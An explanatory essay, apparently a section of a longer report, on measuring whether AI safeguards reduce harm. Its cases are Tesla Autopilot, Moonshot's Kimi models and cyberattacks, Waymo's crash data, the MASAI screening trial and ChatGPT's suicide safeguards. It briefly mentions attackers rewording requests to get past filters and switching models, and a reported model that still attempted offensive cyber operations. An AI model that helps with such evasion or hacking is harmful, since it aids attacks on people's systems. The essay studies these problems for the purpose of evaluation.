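Tesla's reports showed that from July 2018 to March 2021, cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas using only the standard safety features. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined how much of this difference came from where people used Autopilot.

A study of drivers in and around Boston had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as motorways. Only 30% of the other miles were on such roads. National data showed that crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off the motorway. If the motorway crash rate is 1 and Autopilot has no effect at all, the expected rates are:

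Autopilot miles: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

other miles: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

A useless system would therefore appear 37% safer. Goodall recalculated the crash rates with and without Autopilot as if 28% of miles, the national share, had been on motorways, and Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot.

The 10% is also uncertain, because it depends on which crashes Tesla counted. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Goodall thought the closest match in the national data was all crashes serious enough to report to the police. For airbag crashes alone, the national rate was slightly higher on motorways than elsewhere, and Autopilot would have looked about 47% safer after the same adjustment. That rate is based on roughly nine crashes, so it is poor evidence in Autopilot's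 favour, but it shows how much an adjustment for exposure can depend on how a crash is defined.

Driving with Autopilot may also differ from driving without it in more than road type, because drivers often turn Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a motorway, when crashes are more likely. Comparing Teslas with all cars would add a difference in age, because few Tesla owners are under 25, the age group that crashes most. Adjusting for age raised Goodall's estimates of Tesla's crash rates by 11%.

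Differences in how models are used can mislead AI developers in the same way, for example when one model mainly helps programmers and another mainly talks to the public. Developers should compare the two models within each kind of use.

### Users and attackers who adapt

People may take more risks when they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medicines, and 2% are wrong. If 60% of users check with a pharmacist before acting, 80 people rely on a wrong answer. The developer then halves the error rate to 1%, but users notice the improvement and only 20% still check, so 80 people again rely on a wrong answer.

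Outcome data would correctly show no improvement in this case, because the safety measure itself increased users' trust. A test of the chatbot's accuracy would not measure that increase. Users save themselves many trips to the pharmacist, but they are no safer.

Attackers adapt by going elsewhere. Drivers may similarly avoid roads with speed cameras, and Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) controlled for this in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?* Without this control, they could have counted crashes that moved to other roads as crashes prevented.

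If a safety measure only moves attacks elsewhere, using a comparison group can make it look even more effective. Say criminals use each of two AI models for 100 attacks a month. One developer adds a filter, and criminals move 40 of their attacks to the other model. Attacks using the filtered model fall by 40%, to 60, while attacks using the other rise to 140. Comparing the two models makes the filter seem to have cut attacks by 57%, although the total is still 200.

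Attackers have other models to choose from. Many are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and run them without the developer's supervision. US and British government testers examined one of these, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations or attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

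### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A hospital's warning system flags 100 patients who seem likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 50 of them would, but doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of those cases, so only 10 patients get worse. Anyone who compares the warnings with the outcomes will conclude that 90 were false alarms, when only 50 were. A system retrained on these records may rate such patients as fairly safe and stop flagging them.

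Tests of AI models can look wrong for the same reason. For example, a developer might find before release that a model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, add strict safeguards, and then see no attack. The test may have overstated the risk, or the safeguards may have prevented an attack. If developers always give the strongest safeguards to the models with the worst scores, those models could even do the least harm, and a researcher would then find that worse scores predict less harm.

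The hospital can separate the two explanations by first recording warnings without showing them to staff. If 50% of flagged patients deteriorate in this period and 10% do once doctors see the warnings, the warnings prevented about 40 cases per 100 flagged patients, provided the two groups were similar. AI developers can test a filter the same way by logging what it would block without blocking it. Whether they should depends on how sure they already are that blocking prevents harm.

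### Moonshot's filtering and the rise in cyberattacks

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. To limit misuse, it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
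|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score by 9.5 percentage points compared with a version trained with the material left in, which is a good approximation of the counterfactual. Comparing the two released models, K3 and K3.1 Pro, would instead suggest that the removal more than doubled hacking ability, because Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more training, which improved its hacking along with its other skills. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says it is rare to be able to compare versions trained with and without such a removal, and suggests that other developers could publish the same comparison.

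The benefit to the world could be smaller than 9.5 points because of displacement. Attackers who can't get the unfiltered version can use DeepSeek's model, which solves 85.7% of the tasks. For an attacker who always picks the better of the two open models, the removal lowered the share of tasks solved by 4.8 points.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). A critic might blame Moonshot for releasing a model that can hack so well, and Moonshot might reply that attacks would have risen even faster without the removal, but we can't tell from the attack figures who is right.

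The rise began in September, before K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, so the model can't have started it. Several other things changed at about the same time. The NCSC attributes the faster and more persistent attacks to software that lets AI agents carry them out, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that free tools of this kind, such as Artex and Cairn, appeared this year. By late November a security company had found such tools running on 8,105 host computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

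Moonshot also tested a skill that these attacks seem to require very little of. According to Maier, the model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The attackers the NCSC describes mostly rely on leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. A model could lose much of its ability to write exploits and still be capable enough for these attackers.

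A likelihood ratio shows that the attack count is weak evidence about whether the removal worked. Suppose there were 100 attacks a month before the release, and an analyst thinks that without the removal any number from 100 to 300 would have been equally likely afterwards. If the removal prevented 5% of attacks, the range would be 95 to 285. Any count from 100 to 285 is then about 1.05 times (200/190) as likely if the removal had this effect as if it had none. A 5% reduction is also a generous assumption. If a tenth of attackers used K3.1 Pro and the removal stopped a tenth of their attacks, the total would fall by 1%. National suicide rates are similarly weak evidence about a single chatbot's safeguards.

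### Designs that give a fairer comparison

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random who gets a safeguard, as Swedish researchers did with AI in breast screening. Apart from the safeguard, the two groups then differ only by chance, even in things nobody thought to measure. A new hacking tool or a news story affects both groups.

Random assignment gives a reliable comparison only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. An attacker blocked by a filter can open a second account and may be assigned to the group without it. Developers should therefore randomize by person rather than by conversation, and sometimes by whole company or region. They also need to detect harm equally well in both groups. If the safeguard includes a button for reporting problems, the protected group may appear to have more of them.

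A staggered rollout gives everyone the safeguard, but at different times. The region that is still waiting shows how harm might have changed without it. Statisticians call this comparison difference-in-differences:

| | Harms before | Harms after |
|---|---|---|
| Region with the safeguard | 100 | 120 |
| Region still waiting | 80 | 120 |

Harm rose by 40 in the waiting region. If harm in the protected region would also have risen by 40 without the safeguard, it would have reached 140, so the safeguard prevented 20 harms. If it would have risen by the same percentage as in the waiting region, it would have reached 150, so the safeguard prevented 30. The method assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends, but we can't tell from these four numbers whether they would have, or whether the trends would have been parallel in number or in percentage. The assumption is more believable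 if the regions moved together for a long time beforehand. Choosing the order of the rollout at random is better still. The delay between the two rollouts also has to be long enough for harms to surface.

Srivastava and Sah suggest applying this method to laws that require human review of AI decisions earlier in some places than in others. That could work, but governments often pass laws after something has gone wrong, so harm may fall afterwards through regression to the mean. Srivastava and Sah also suggest using cut-offs. If a bank's rules require a person to check every payment above $10,000, researchers can compare payments of $9,990 with payments of $10,010, which should be alike in other ways. The comparison fails if fraudsters know the rule and stay just below the limit, and it reveals little about payments of a million dollars.

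They also suggest finding an instrument, something that affects who gets a safety measure but has no other effect on harm. A random technical fault that turned off a filter for some users might qualify. The long failure of Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms would not, because it affected contractors doing assigned work and left the public's filters on.

Without random assignment, researchers can look for a comparison group that resembles the treated one. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* describes a study that compared camera sites with 4,787 randomly sampled points on the road network. The researchers used a "doubly robust" method, which models both which sites get cameras and how many crashes to expect at each site. It gives a sound estimate if either model is right, but the data must still include every important difference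 between the sites. That requirement is hard to meet with data about AI users. For instance, parents who switch on a chatbot's parental controls probably also watch their children more closely, which no log records.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers who can't rule out a hidden confounder can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain their result. Srivastava and Sah recommend the E-value for this. If RR is the observed risk ratio, written so that it is above 1,

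E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Autopilot's raw crash rate was 0.57 times that of the other Teslas. The risk ratio (RR) for driving without Autopilot is therefore 1/0.57, or 1.75, which gives an E-value of 2.9. A confounder could explain the whole difference if it were 2.9 times as common without Autopilot as with it and also made crashes 2.9 times as likely.

Srivastava and Sah write that a confounder must reach the E-value on both counts, which isn't quite right. A weaker link on one side can be offset by a stronger one on the other. The largest ratio that a confounder can produce by itself is

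(a × b)/(a + b − 1)

where a is how many times as common the confounder is in one group as in the other, and b is how many times it multiplies the risk. Driving off the motorway made up 70% of miles without Autopilot and 7% with it, so a is 10. It roughly doubled the crash rate, so b is 2.01, well below 2.9. The formula gives 1.83, which is more than the observed 1.75. Road type could therefore have explained everything, even though one of its links was weaker than the E-value. Goodall's fuller calculation found that it explained most of the difference.

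A large E-value is reassuring only if no plausible confounder is that strong, which someone who knows the subject has to judge. The E-value also doesn't cover unreported harm, for which Srivastava and Sah propose separate bounds. If people report 60 harms with a safeguard and 100 without it, and between 20% and 60% of harms get reported in each group, the true numbers could be 100 to 300 with the safeguard and 167 to 500 without it. Because these ranges overlap, the safeguard could have increased harm.

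### When withholding a safeguard is wrong or pointless

A randomised trial of a safeguard requires some people to go without it. In medicine this is usually acceptable when doctors don't know which treatment is better. It would be indefensible for a developer to stop giving half of its suicidal users a crisis line number to see how many more died. The developer could instead compare two promising ways of encouraging people to call. If it can only introduce a new safeguard gradually, it can choose at random who gets it first without making anyone wait longer than necessary. It should also decide in advance what result would end the trial early.

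For harms as rare as biological attacks, withholding a safeguard to test it exposes people to danger and teaches us almost nothing, because there would probably be too few attacks to compare. Getting enough attacks for a comparison would mean allowing an unacceptable amount of harm.

Open-weight models are also unsuitable for a trial because the developer can't decide who uses which version. Moonshot would have to publish both versions of K3.1 Pro, and attackers would download the one that was better at hacking.

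Some safeguards don't need a trial because we already understand how they work. For example, if software denies an agent permission to delete a database, the developer doesn't have to give half of its customers an agent with that permission to learn whether the restriction works.

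## Two cases where outcome data worked: driverless cars and breast screening

Outcome data can give a clear answer when harms are common enough and someone counts them properly. Such data exist for two AI systems: the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, and software that helps Swedish radiologists read breast scans. In both cases, the question was whether the AI system did better than the people who did the job before, which is easier to answer than whether a particular safety measure works.

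### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
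|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The gap between three serious crashes and the human figure of 58 is too large for chance to explain, even though three crashes would normally be too few to learn much from. If we take the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

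Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator has required since 2021, so outsiders can check them. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), describe the several adjustments needed to make the two comparable.

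Location matters most when comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo uses local records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Waymo also corrects for unreported crashes. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 47% (1/0.68 ≈ 1.47). Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to its figures for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

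Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also distort the comparison. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If Waymo counted each human crash once but divided by the total miles driven by all human-driven vehicles, human drivers would look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

The data still lag somewhat, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the case as "unknown" until it has one. Waymo's previous release, which ran to March 2026, also implied three serious crashes, so another 50.7 million miles added none. At the earlier rate, there was about an even chance of no serious crashes over that distance, but missing police reports would also leave the count unchanged.

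### An independent study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dealt with the reporting problem by removing the driverless-car crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736 with a usable description. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo car. Those 64 incidents over about 50 million miles put Waymo's crash rate 68% below the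 human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The close agreement on injuries is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two methods rest on different assumptions. The results agree less for San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study imply 76% fewer. The human injury rate there is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's data and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' data. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive.

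Even with the least favourable numbers from both sources, Waymo's own injury rate across all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, is 55% below the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that many drivers would never report. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark, but Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human rate with either one.

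### The critics

Empty cars lower the injury count because nobody is inside to get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. At least 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo car caused only property damage, compared with 81% of the crashes with an empty one. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as crashes with occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 81% to about 74%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as injury crashes.

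Other critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that they think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's best answer is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference. However, this evidence comes from Waymo and its partner, and Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluations for this reason.

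Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures like Waymo's can work as public relations and understate unusual failures. Events in November 2026 support this concern. California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service after one car drove into a construction zone and another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Waymo then recalled the software in all 4,488 of its cars. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11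 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

These incidents wouldn't affect Waymo's safety comparison, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. But a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could easily kill someone, so California had good reason to act before anyone was hurt. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still have a dangerous weakness on freeways.

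### Deaths and software versions

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. At the human rate in their data, we would expect about 1.1, so cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

At the same human rate, Waymo's full distance to June 2026 would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars reduce fatal crashes by 80%, the data now have about a two-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant difference, so a useful comparison may be fairly close. The distance is also almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't say whether any of its three most serious crashes was fatal.

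Comparing software versions is much harder. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would reduce statistical power. In June, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the sample-size formula used earlier for chatbots gives the distance and time that each of two versions would need:

| Kind of crash | Reduction to detect | Miles for each version | Time for each version |
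|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50% | 4,250 million | 20 years |
| Any reported injury | 50% | 70 million | 4 months |
| Any reported injury | 20% | 520 million | 2.5 years |
| Any reported injury | 10% | 2,200 million | 11 years |

A larger fleet would shorten these times, but Waymo changes its software far more often than every few years. For example, after a May 2026 crash in which a car lost sight of a police officer's hand signal, Waymo sent out a fix between mid-September and early November.

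Waymo's last two data releases show how hard it is to detect a change. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives about 27 injury crashes between April and June 2026, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. This 25% fall could reflect better software, but a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in seven even if nothing had changed. Waymo also drove in a different mix of cities in those months.

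A bad update can also go unnoticed in pooled data. If one version doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, or two and a half weeks of driving, it would add about seven crashes to the total of 183, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

Waymo's data therefore support its release process as a whole. Before each release, the company tests the new software against a set of acceptance criteria, and the software that passed has crashed much less often than human drivers. Waymo uses the data in much the same way, to check the process after the fact. But nobody can tell from the crash record which criteria matter. Waymo might be able to drop half of them without causing more crashes, or one of them might be preventing most of the harm.

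### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI support. According to *Screening performance and characteristics*, the Transpara software sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped radiologists detect cancers. Random assignment makes confounding much less of a problem than in Waymo's comparison.

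The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that if it was worse than the standard method, it was worse by no more than a margin they had set in advance. This was a sensible aim because a method that saves radiologists' time is worth having even if it finds no more cancers.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical’s Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers* summarises the trial's earlier findings as 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

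Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that screening misses matters more. The last results came from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which therefore counted interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

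HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 women compared with 93, or 12% fewer. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed non-inferiority, which was its aim, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The software maker's announcement, ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), nevertheless puts the 12% reduction in its headline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction, the researchers would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as they had.

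One difference was statistically significant. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a measure called sensitivity. According to the medical reference service epocrates, both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. But sensitivity can rise without any fall in missed cancers:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening/(cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

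The published figures imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other extra tumours might have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early could still help, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these cases. ScreenPoint Medical also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, which is encouraging but rests on even fewer cases than the overall 12% reduction.

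The trial tested one version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). ScreenPoint Medical now calls the software Transpara Detection. The new name doesn't mean the software has changed, but a hospital relying on the trial should ask which version it would receive.

If the software version is different, researchers could run it on stored scans from the trial. They already know which women later developed cancer, so they wouldn't have to wait another two years. This would test the software but not how radiologists respond to it. Waymo similarly simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

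### What made the data usable

Both cases have an outcome that somebody reliably counts. Waymo's sensors detect collisions and the law requires the company to report them, while a woman with a growing tumour will usually see a doctor eventually. Counting still takes work, and Teoh and colleagues warn that researchers can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

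The exposure is also known in both cases. MASAI's researchers knew how many women they had screened, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Waymo's competitors don't, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash per mile, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Teoh and colleagues found ten reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, a rival company, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

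A fair comparison was possible because people had already been doing the same job. Human drivers have decades of crash records, and Swedish hospitals could keep using two radiologists for half the women in the trial. Many uses of AI, such as a chatbot that talks to millions of people late at night, don't replace anyone whose record we could check.

Finally, the system and its surroundings stayed similar enough for old results to remain relevant. MASAI's final report covers the same software version as its earlier ones. Waymo's software kept changing, but it was still driving on city streets, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both of its latest releases. Tumours don't adapt to detection software, and other drivers have little reason to try to make a Waymo crash, but criminals who want help from a chatbot can keep rewording a request until it gets past the filter.

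## Chatbot safeguards against suicide: a case without usable outcome data

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The most important question about the update is whether fewer users died by suicide. OpenAI's reports on the update measure only the chatbot's answers, and public data on deaths isn't enough to answer the question, even though governments record deaths and ChatGPT has a huge number of users.

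### What OpenAI measured

The earlier figure, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Among a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people.

The estimate is uncertain because even a good detector can produce more false flags than correct ones when the thing it detects is rare. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

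OpenAI tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share of answers that complied with its "desired behaviors" rose from 77% for the August version of the model to 91% for the new one. OpenAI defined those behaviours itself, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Software graded the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the graders in its standard safety tests are language models.

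The size of the improvement depends on the measure:

| Measure | Bad answers before | Bad answers after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Standard test, self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Standard test, self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Clinicians' ratings, compared with the older GPT-4o | not given | not given | 52% |
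| Ordinary traffic, OpenAI's estimate | not given | not given | 65% |

OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose conversations likely to produce bad answers. The 9% error rate therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer.

Choosing test cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. If a developer builds a test entirely from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's test is much less extreme, since the August model passed most of it. The estimate from ordinary traffic avoids this problem but still relies on OpenAI's own detection and standards.

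Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some clinicians may dispute part of what OpenAI counts as progress. Still, the automated tests, the clinicians' ratings and the traffic estimate all showed improvement, and together they are decent evidence that the answers got better.

### Later updates and outside tests

OpenAI has since tried to catch warning signs that build up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's latest changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell what share of unsafe responses the changes removed. An increase from 40% to 60% would remove a third of them, while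 an increase from 60% to 90% would remove three quarters.

In August 2026 the independent nonprofit Transluce released a study that tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study*, this testing also found progress, with newer models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

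Transluce also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same answer. A test that only checks whether a chatbot recommends a crisis line would pass many of these answers.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections and can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that the chatbot failed to direct users to appropriate help in over 25% of the situations that experts designed to require it.

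OpenAI replied that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*. OpenAI may be right, but its own difficult tests don't reflect ordinary use either.

Better answers on any of these tests might not mean fewer deaths. A chatbot can comply with a rule by ending a conversation, but Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that this could harm a user by abandoning them in a crisis.

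### A trial large enough to detect a change in deaths

Suppose users have a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the US rate, and a safeguard reduces it by 10%. The earlier formula for comparing two rates gives the exposure that a randomised trial would need:

T = 7.84 × (0.00014 + 0.000126)/(0.000014)² = 10.6 million user-years in each group

As with any rare harm, detecting a 10% reduction in suicides would require a trial large enough to include about 1,490 deaths without the safeguard and 1,341 with it, which means 10.6 million user-years in each group. If OpenAI randomly divided a billion users into two groups, each would reach that total in about eight days. But the safeguard would have to take effect within those eight days, which is doubtful because some harmful conversations go on for months. A year-long trial would need only about 2% of the users, so the rarity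 of suicide alone does not rule out a trial.

A 10% reduction would be a very large effect, though. Nobody knows in what share of suicides a bad answer is decisive, but if the update prevents 65% of bad answers, that share would have to be about 15% for suicides to fall by 10%. If the share were 1.5%, suicides would fall by about 1%, and detecting that would take 1.1 billion user-years in each group, or more than two years with all one billion users enrolled.

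A trial could be much smaller if it included only people at high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, saying that three or four in every 100 people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. At that rate, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 85,000 user-years in each group. The users ChatGPT flags are probably at lower risk on average, so a trial of them would need more user-years.

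The practical obstacles are harder to overcome. OpenAI would have to learn which users had died, but death records list legal names, and some people use ChatGPT without an account. An account may go inactive because its user died or because they switched to Gemini. If researchers could identify only 30% of the deaths in each group, they would need about 35 million user-years per group instead of 10.6 million.

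Participants could solve this problem by giving their names and agreeing to a search of death records. But the people most at risk of suicide may be the least likely to agree. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone who hides such thoughts from the people closest to her may not want to share them with researchers. If OpenAI searched the records without consent, it would link people's most private messages to their names and deaths.

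Withholding the safeguard is also hard to justify. If it reduced suicides by 10%, about 149 more people would die in the group without it. Comparing two promising safeguards would avoid this problem but probably need even more participants, because the difference between them would be smaller.

Users can also turn to other chatbots, which makes the two groups more alike. If this weakened the effect from 10% to 8%, the trial would need about 17 million user-years per group.

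### National suicide rates

*What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (Omary and Huddleston, 2026) argues from national trends that chatbots are probably not an important cause of suicide. The US suicide rate began to climb around 2000, then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018, while generative AI spread. Omary and Huddleston write that if chatbots were an important cause, the suicide rate should have risen as generative AI spread.

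This is some evidence against a very large harmful effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it can't explain what happened between 2018 and its release. Crisis lines also affect suicide, and in July 2022 the United States launched 988, a short telephone number for its suicide and crisis line.

Patel and colleagues compared suicides among young people after the 988 launch with the number expected from earlier trends (HealthDay, 2026) and found about 11% fewer (Fortune, 2026). If 988 lowered suicides by 11% and chatbots raised them by 5%, the total would still be 6.5% below the expected level, and anyone looking only at the national figures might conclude that chatbots were harmless.

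The researchers could look for 988's effect because its use varied by place and age. Suicides fell further below expectations in the ten states where calls rose most, and the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less. England, which had no comparable line, saw no similar change. These comparisons make it more plausible that 988 saved lives, though the researchers can't be certain it was the only cause. When a ChatGPT update reaches every state and England at about the same time, researchers can't make similar comparisons.

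The effect of a single update could also be too small to see. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. If a safeguard prevented 1% of suicides in half the population, the US total would fall by about 240 a year, from roughly 48,000 (14 per 100,000 people). Chance alone typically makes the totals in two successive years differ by about that much.

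### What a lawsuit can establish

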